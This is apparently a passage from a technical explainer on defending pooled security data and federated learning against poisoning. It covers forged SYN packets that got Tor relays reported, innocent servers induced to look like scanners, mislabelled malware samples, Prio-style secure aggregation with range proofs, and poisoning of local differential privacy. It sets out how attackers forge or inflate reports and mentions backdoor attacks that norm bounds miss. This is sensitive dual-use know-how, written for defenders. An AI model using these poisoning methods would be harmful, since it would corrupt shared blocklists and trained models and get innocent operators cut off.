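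### When honest clients report forged traffic

All these checks test whether a client is telling the truth. In the 2024 campaign that forged connection attempts from Tor relays, the clients truthfully reported what they received. If a check requires at least ten reports, an attacker can meet that threshold by sending a forged packet to each of ten honest clients. Trust scores do not filter out these reports either, because the deceived clients have excellent records.

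The forgery works because the sender of an internet packet writes the return address on it, and many networks don't check that it is genuine. A normal connection begins with three packets:

1. The caller sends a request to connect, known as a SYN packet.
2. The receiver replies to the return address with a number that is hard to guess.
3. The caller sends an acknowledgement based on that number.

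A forger can easily send the first packet of a TCP handshake from someone else's address. The reply goes to the innocent owner of that address, so the forger never sees the number that the third packet must acknowledge and can't complete the connection. A client that reported an address only after a completed connection would have ignored the forged packets.

Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator, described a company that sent automated complaints about any address from which it seemed to have received a single SYN packet on port 22. Corallo (2024), in *Re: A plea to ignore abuse reports*, quotes his account on a mailing list for network operators. The company told Bourdon that it had logged 1.3 billion attacks in 24 hours. It also said it looked up the addresses on VirusTotal, but a bad reputation there doesn't show who sent a particular packet.

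Requiring a completed connection excludes many real scanners, which stop once the receiver's first reply shows that the port is open. They often break off with a reset packet, but an innocent machine also sends one when it gets a reply to a request it never made, so the reset doesn't distinguish the two. Firewalls that silently drop unwanted traffic can't complete connections either, and their logs are a large part of what services like DShield collect. Some protocols have no opening exchange to complete.

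A reasonable compromise is to accept the weaker evidence for statistics but require the stronger evidence for blocking. A forged SYN packet would then add to the count of probes on port 22, where it does little harm, but it could not put its source address on a blocklist.

### When the traffic is real but the sender is innocent

A completed connection proves which machine sent the packets, but not who caused it to send them. *Advisory* (2026), a notice on the Tor relay operators' mailing list, describes how an outsider can get a server to send traffic that makes it look guilty. The hosting company Hetzner monitors its customers' servers for apparent scanning of other networks. If a customer doesn't respond to a warning in time, Hetzner may cut the server off, though it says a person checks each case first.

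Many servers contact other machines at a stranger's request. A mail server looks up the domain of every message it receives, a social network fetches a preview of each link that users post, and a Tor relay connects to other relays. An outsider can send emails or post links that make such a server contact enough addresses to look like a scanner. Checks for forged return addresses don't help, because the attack doesn't use them. Routing failures have also set off scan detection without an attacker, because relays and other servers kept trying to reach networks that had disappeared.

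The notice concerns one company's detection system, but the same trick should work against a shared blocklist. An attacker could post a link to a decoy machine that reports to the list. The social network's server would connect to the decoy properly and then appear as an attacker.

It helps to know what the accused machine does. Kujau (2026) asked other relay operators about a complaint from Hetzner that listed some 500 packets in five minutes, nearly all addressed to other Tor relays. Ralph Seichter replied that he had received such complaints for more than a year. He uses a small program to check that the addresses in each complaint belong to known Tor relays, then tells Hetzner that the traffic is routine, and Hetzner has accepted this every time. A blocklist aggregator could run the same check before listing an address, since the list of relays is public. No such list exists for mail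 servers or link previews, so someone would have to look at what the connections contained.

### Harmless files that look like malware

The altered ransomware files on VirusTotal pose the same problem, with files instead of packets, because the antivirus companies that labelled them were honest. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, includes the case. *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early write-up, states that most of the altered files would not run.

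Running each file in an isolated test machine before accepting its label is the equivalent of waiting for a completed connection. This check would have excluded the broken variants, but also some genuine malware that does not run when it detects a test machine.

According to AVID, the variants also shared 74% to 98% of their code, had the same compile time and arrived within a short period. An aggregator could treat such a group as one sample, much as Cheung's method merges all the records from one client. A more careful attacker would change the compile time, which is only a field in the file, but making hundreds of variants with little code in common takes much more work.

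Lan, Demetrio and colleagues describe a harder case, which they call label spoofing. The attacker adds a tiny malicious pattern to a harmless program, and antivirus products that look for the pattern label the program as malware. Classifiers trained on those labels then learn the mistake. The programs can still run normally, so the aggregator would have to check whether they do anything harmful, not just whether they run. Requiring several products to agree would help only if they don't all look for the same pattern.

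### Getting a false entry out again

Since some forged evidence will get through, operators also need a quick way to remove it. In Help Net Security's article, Honey recommends recording which upstream change brought in each entry, so the operator can undo a whole import within minutes. Without that record, someone has to search the database for everything a bad import affected.

An operator can also require a person to review an import before it takes effect if it is much larger than usual or would block addresses many customers use. As with the alarms on F-Secure's category thresholds, an attacker can get around this kind of limit by adding false entries gradually. Review also delays blocking, which does the most harm during a real attack, and a sudden wave of new blocklist entries may be a sign of one.

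Relying on victims' complaints to correct a blocklist is slow. In the data from Liu and colleagues, only about a quarter of complaints arrived within 30 days of detection, and half took more than 120 days. Some victims never find out why customers can't reach them, and the harm to them would be shorter if entries expired unless new evidence arrived.

Complaints also lose their value when too many are false. Corallo wrote that large hosting companies receive so many worthless abuse reports that they can't investigate them properly. He discards all reports from networks that don't answer requests for more information, which he says lets him handle the real ones.

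In the Tor case, investigators found the source of the forged packets and had it shut down on November 7, 2024, less than three weeks after the first complaints. A day later, the Tor Project was still helping relay operators get their hosting accounts back, and some providers were still blocking the servers that maintain the network's list of relays.

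## Can reports be checked if the server cannot read them?

All the checks so far require the aggregator to read each report. Some organisations won't allow that, because a table of process launches reveals what software they run, and a model update can reveal details of its training data. *Secure aggregation* uses cryptography to let the aggregator compute the total of all reports without reading any individual report.

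A common method uses random masks that cancel out. Suppose two clients have counts of 2 and 5 and agree on the random number 700. The first adds it and sends 702, and the second subtracts it and sends −695. The aggregator can't work out either count, but the two reports still add up to 7.

If a third client sends a masked count of 1,000,000, the aggregator sees only a total of 1,000,007. It can't tell which client is responsible, or apply a sign rule or a cap to any individual count. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but can't stop clients from submitting malformed updates. The usual remedy is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a client show that a hidden number obeys a rule without revealing anything else about it.

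### Splitting a count between two servers

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) replaces the single aggregator with a few servers, ideally run by different organisations. Each client splits its count into random *shares*, one for each server. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Prio's tests mostly used 87-bit numbers, but the prime 97 is enough for an example.

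| | Share for server A | Share for server B | Sum, wrapped at 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client with a count of 5 | 62 | 40 | 5 |
| Client with a count of 3 | 15 | 85 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 28 | 8 |

The first client picks 62 at random, then chooses 40 so that the two add up to 102, which wraps to 5. Server A learns nothing from 62, since any count could have produced it. Each server adds up its own column, and only these two totals become public.

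Nothing yet stops a client from splitting 60 instead of 5. It could also submit −1, which is the same as 96 modulo 97. Checking that every count lies between 0 and some limit therefore rejects both negative and oversized counts. The prime also has to be larger than the largest possible total, or the sum of honest counts could wrap around.

### A range check on a hidden count

Suppose the servers accept counts from 0 to 7. The client writes its count x as three binary digits and sends shares of the digits along with shares of x. The report is valid if

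x = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂

and b(b − 1) = 0 for each digit b. When arithmetic wraps at a prime, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so each digit must be 0 or 1.

| Submitted count | b₀, b₁, b₂ | b(b − 1) for each digit | Do the digits add up to the count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Accept |
| 12 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 6 | Yes | Reject |
| 12 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | No, they give 4 | Reject |
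| −4 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 2 | Yes | Reject |

Written out as additions and multiplications, the rule forms an *arithmetic circuit*. The servers can do the additions separately, each on its own shares. Multiplication is harder because multiplying the shares separately doesn't give shares of the product. The client therefore does the three multiplications itself and proves that it did them correctly:

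1. The client finds a polynomial f that passes through b₀, b₁ and b₂ at the points 1, 2 and 3, and a polynomial g that passes through b₀ − 1, b₁ − 1 and b₂ − 1 at the same points. It gives each a random value at point 0 to hide the digits.
2. It multiplies them to get h = f × g. The values of h at points 1, 2 and 3 are the three products in the rule.
3. It sends the servers shares of f(0), g(0) and the coefficients of h. Each server can work out its shares of f and g from these and its shares of the digits.
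4. The servers pick a random point r and check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r).
5. They combine their shares of the three products and of x − b₀ − 2b₁ − 4b₂, and accept the report if all four results are zero.

Step 4 works because two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. With M multiplications, a false h passes for at most 2M + 1 values of r. That is 7 of the 97 possible values in the example, but less than one in 10²⁵ with Prio's 87-bit numbers.

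The servers still have to multiply f(r) by g(r) without revealing either. To help them do this, the client sends them shares of two random numbers and of their product. The servers mask f(r) and g(r) with the random numbers and calculate the result from the masked values. A dishonest client could send a wrong product, but it has to do so before the servers choose r. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh multiply the equation in step 4 by r so that a wrong product can't cancel out a false h.

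### What Prio costs and whom it trusts

In one test, clients answered a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions. Each client needed 26 milliseconds to prepare its report, and five servers spent less than 2 milliseconds processing it. For private sums, five servers spread around the world ran 5.7 times slower than a system without privacy. With an older type of zero-knowledge proof, they ran 267 times slower than that same system.

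Prio keeps reports private as long as at least one server is honest, however many clients are malicious, but its range check is reliable only if all the servers are honest. A dishonest server can make the check reject valid reports, or it can add a false number to its own total, so an attacker who breaks into one server can corrupt the result without poisoning any reports.

Process launches are harder to handle than survey answers. A client's list of pairs would reveal what it runs, so every client would have to submit a count, usually zero, for every pair on a common list. With the 41,975 pairs in F-Secure's attack study and ten binary digits per count, the client would need about 420,000 multiplications, one per digit. Prio's client took 0.22 seconds for 1,000 four-digit binary numbers, or 4,000 multiplications, so the same computer would need at least 20 seconds. A common list also leaves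 out pairs that nobody has seen before, which are among the most relevant to anomaly detection.

### Proving that a whole vector is within bounds

A model update can have hundreds of thousands of weights, and the aggregator must limit the update's norm as well as each entry.

*Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (Talwar, 2022) describes how several servers can estimate an update's norm without any proof from the client. The servers generate a table of random numbers and use it to compress their shares of the update into much shorter lists. This compression, called a random projection, roughly preserves the norm. Each server adds noise to its compressed share, and one server combines the shares and rejects the update if the norm of the result is too large.

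The noise that protects the client also makes the test less precise. With two servers, a fairly strict privacy setting (ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶) and a compressed list of 200 numbers, Talwar's formulas guarantee that the servers will catch an oversized update 999 times in 1,000 only if its norm is at least about 230 times the limit. With privacy ten times weaker (ε = 10), the figure falls to about 23. Either is better than no limit, but both are far looser than the bounds of 1.5 to 5 times a reference norm in the oilfield study.

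*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) lets a client prove exact bounds to a single server. A whole number x lies between 0 and 7 if x(7 − x) is not negative, and 4x(7 − x) + 1 is then always the sum of three squares. For x = 5 it is 41, or 6² + 2² + 1². For x = 12 it is −239, which can't be a sum of squares. The client proves that it knows three numbers whose squares add up to this value, and that none is large enough to make the sum wrap around. A count of up to 65,535 needs three extra numbers, compared with 16 binary digits in Prio.

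ACORN has two versions. ACORN-detect detects an invalid report but must then abandon the round, so one malicious client can repeatedly halt the system. ACORN-robust identifies cheating clients and removes their reports, but it needs many more message exchanges.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduces those exchanges to three rounds. Each client encrypts its vector with a short key and splits the key among a group of helper clients. The server adds up the encrypted vectors, the helpers add up their shares of the keys, and the combined key decrypts only the total. Each client proves that its vector is within bounds and correctly encrypted, and the server leaves out any client whose proof fails.

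*SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues, 2025) addresses Prio's weakness against dishonest servers. It uses four servers. A client splits each number into four pieces and gives each server a different set of three, so no server can reconstruct the number alone. Each piece is held by three servers, so if one lies about it, the other two can outvote it. A dishonest server also can't stop the calculation or exclude an honest client.

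| System | Servers | Dishonest clients | What the servers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | Two or more | Any number | One must be honest for privacy, all for valid totals |
| Talwar's norm check | Two or more | Any number, but the limit is approximate | One must be honest for privacy, all for valid totals |
| ACORN-detect | One | It notices them but stops the round | Follow the protocol for valid totals |
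| ACORN-robust | One | It removes them, up to a set share of clients | Follow the protocol |
| SCIF | Four or more | All but one | Fewer than a third may be dishonest |
| Armadillo | One | Together with clients that drop out, fewer than a third | Follow the protocol |

Bell and colleagues designed ACORN-detect to keep reports private even from a malicious server. Ma and colleagues dispute that it does, arguing that the usual method of proving such privacy doesn't work when clients must also prove that their inputs are valid.

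### How long the proofs take

When Bell and colleagues tested ACORN-detect on a laptop, a client took 18.8 seconds and sent 211 kilobytes for a report with 65,536 entries of up to 65,535 each. A recent phone took about three times as long. That many entries would be enough to hold a count of every pair in F-Secure's attack study.

In federated learning, the time that proofs add depends on the model. For a small image classifier with 62,000 weights, proving a norm bound raised a client's time per round from 0.86 to 18.8 seconds. For a text model with 818,000 weights, the time less than doubled, from 285 to 520 seconds, because training already took most of it. The proofs added at most 5% to the data each client sent.

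Bell and colleagues didn't time ACORN-robust, but Ma and colleagues estimated its running time by counting its operations. They report that Armadillo can be up to seven times faster, mainly because it needs fewer rounds. For about 16,000 entries, an Armadillo client took 14 seconds to prove that every entry was within a limit, but only 1.3 seconds to prove that the norm was.

Su and colleagues timed SCIF in a 2024 preprint. With four servers and 500 clients submitting 10,000 numbers each, a client needed less than 10 seconds. The servers took 39 seconds when every client was honest and 85 seconds when 40% sent invalid proofs. These times exclude waiting for deadlines. The researchers also used SCIF to collect statistics from a private test copy of the Tor network. Talwar analysed the norm check mathematically and gave no timings.

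Newer designs still use norm bounds. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees hold each update in shares and check its norm before adding it to the total. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients rescale their updates to a fixed norm and prove that they did. It also suggests anonymous signatures that reveal when a client has submitted twice.

### Internet standards based on Prio

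Two draft specifications would let products from different companies use Prio together. The first, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, describes the cryptography. It comes from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The draft defines Prio3, an updated Prio with five variants for counts, sums, lists of sums, histograms and lists in which a client may mark several items. Its editors, Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026), intend it as an informational document rather than a formal standard. The IRTF's steering group has been reviewing version 22 since October 18, 2026. Public implementations already exist, including a library from Cloudflare.

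The second draft, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), covers the messages that clients and servers exchange. Engineers from Divvi Up, Cloudflare and Mozilla began this work in February 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*. Version 20 came out in October 2026. The IETF working group has reached consensus on the draft, but it still needs revisions and is waiting for another document, probably the first draft.

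The protocol's two servers must also reject repeated reports and reports from outside the permitted period. They can do this with encrypted reports because they can still read each report's identifier and timestamp.

Su and colleagues list Apple, Google, Mozilla and the non-profit Internet Security Research Group as users of Prio. No public deployment appears to use it for pooled intrusion detection. The closest security use Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh mention is collecting popular browser homepages to find adware that changes them. They tested Prio on browser statistics, including counts of 16 web addresses, but did not deploy it for that purpose.

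### False values inside the permitted range

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that reports its speed. If the permitted range is 0 to 200 km/h, Prio rejects a report of 100,000 km/h but accepts a report of 150 km/h from a parked car. None of the other systems can detect false reports within the permitted range either.

For launch counts, the proofs therefore give the same guarantee as a cap on readable reports. One client can still hide a pair if doing so takes only a few false launches. Norm bounds have a similar gap. Bell and colleagues cite experiments in which these bounds stopped many backdoor attacks, but not sustained attacks on rare kinds of data.

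A proof can also enforce a rule about the whole report if the operator can write the rule as arithmetic. Suppose at most 0.1% of a client's launches may fall in category 6. The client then has to prove that T − 1,000S is not negative, where T is its total number of launches and S is the number in category 6. An honest report with 50,000 launches, 20 of them in category 6, gives 30,000 and passes. If 1,630 false launches are added to that category, the result is about −1.6 million and the report fails.

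F-Secure's elliptic envelope could in principle be written this way too, but the client has to know the rule to prove that it complied, so an attacker would have the exact boundary. Prio has a variant in which the servers keep the rule secret, but this variant protects privacy only if the servers follow the protocol.

### What the operator can no longer see

Other whole-report tests need data that the server can no longer read. AUROR compares clients' reports with one another, and a history check needs the same client's earlier reports. Training or updating an elliptic envelope takes thousands of readable honest reports, which an operator would have to get from volunteers or its own machines.

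Robust aggregation also becomes harder. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh prove that no compact encoding lets servers calculate an exact median from a sum when there are as many possible values as clients. A histogram works for a small range. If counts run from 0 to 7, each client marks one of eight boxes, and the servers find the median from the total in each box. Counting the clients that saw an item, as Cheung's method for attack statistics does, is even easier because each client submits only 0 or 1.

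When a proof fails, the servers learn that a report is invalid but not what it contained. The operator can't read the report to trace the failure to a maintenance server or a software fault, as F-Secure and Mozilla could. Instead, the operator has to ask the client's owner or rely on error messages from the client software.

Honest clients may also stop appearing in the rejection figures, because their software can clip a large count to the known limit before sending it. A client on a busy server then passes the check every day with a wrong count, and the operator can't tell how often this happens.

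If the servers remove a suspected client after publication and publish a new total, the difference between the two totals reveals that client's report. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe a similar attack, in which someone forces a client offline and compares the totals before and after. Even a single total can reveal too much about a sparse feature. When only one client has seen a pair, the pooled count is that client's count, although the total doesn't show which client it was.

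### When clients add random noise

*Local differential privacy* is a different way to hide reports, and Apple and Google have both used it. Each client adds random noise before sending its report, so it doesn't have to trust any server. In the simplest version, a client answers a yes-or-no question but reverses its answer with probability p. If N clients reply and S say yes, the aggregator estimates the true number of yes answers as

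(S − pN) / (1 − 2p)

An honest client whose true answer is yes adds 1 to this estimate on average. A fake client can skip the noise and always report yes, which adds (1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

| Probability of reversing an answer | Added by one fake yes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 3 |
| 49% | 25.5 |

Stronger privacy gives each fake client more influence. A range check doesn't help, because many honest clients also answer "yes".

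*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) shows how much worse this gets when clients report one item from a long list. In one of the methods it attacks, a client encodes its item as a row of zeros with a single 1, then keeps that 1 with probability ½ and changes each 0 to a 1 with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1). A smaller ε means more privacy.

With 1,000 possible items and ε = 1, q is about 27%, and an honest report contains about 269 ones. An attacker who wants to promote ten items sets all ten to 1, then sets about 259 others to 1 at random so that the total looks normal. After the aggregator corrects for the noise, each fake report adds about 3.2 to each of the ten items, while an honest report adds an average of 1 to a single item. If the items were program pairs, 100 fake clients could make it look as if more than 300 clients had seen each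 of ten rare pairs.

Any row of zeros and ones could come from an honest client, so no validity rule can reject a fake one. Cheu and colleagues, whom Talwar cites, also found that small groups of users can manipulate such systems.

Cao and colleagues tested several defences, including a search for sets of items that appear together in too many reports. The search worked in some cases but not in others, depending partly on how many items the attacker promoted. If the attacker promotes ten items, about two in a million honest reports have a 1 for all of them by chance, so 100 fake reports among a million stand out. With two items, about 72,000 honest reports match by chance, and 100 more make no noticeable difference.

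One later defence, LDPRecover (Sun and colleagues, 2024), estimates how much the fake reports contributed and subtracts that amount, which depends on assumptions about the attack. Another, by Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), has clients prove that they applied the noise correctly. A fake client can then lie only about its item, so on average it has no more influence than an honest one.

Alternatively, clients in Prio can send exact values with range proofs, and the servers can add noise to the total before publishing it. The aggregator then has no client noise to correct for, and a false report can only contribute a value within the permitted range.
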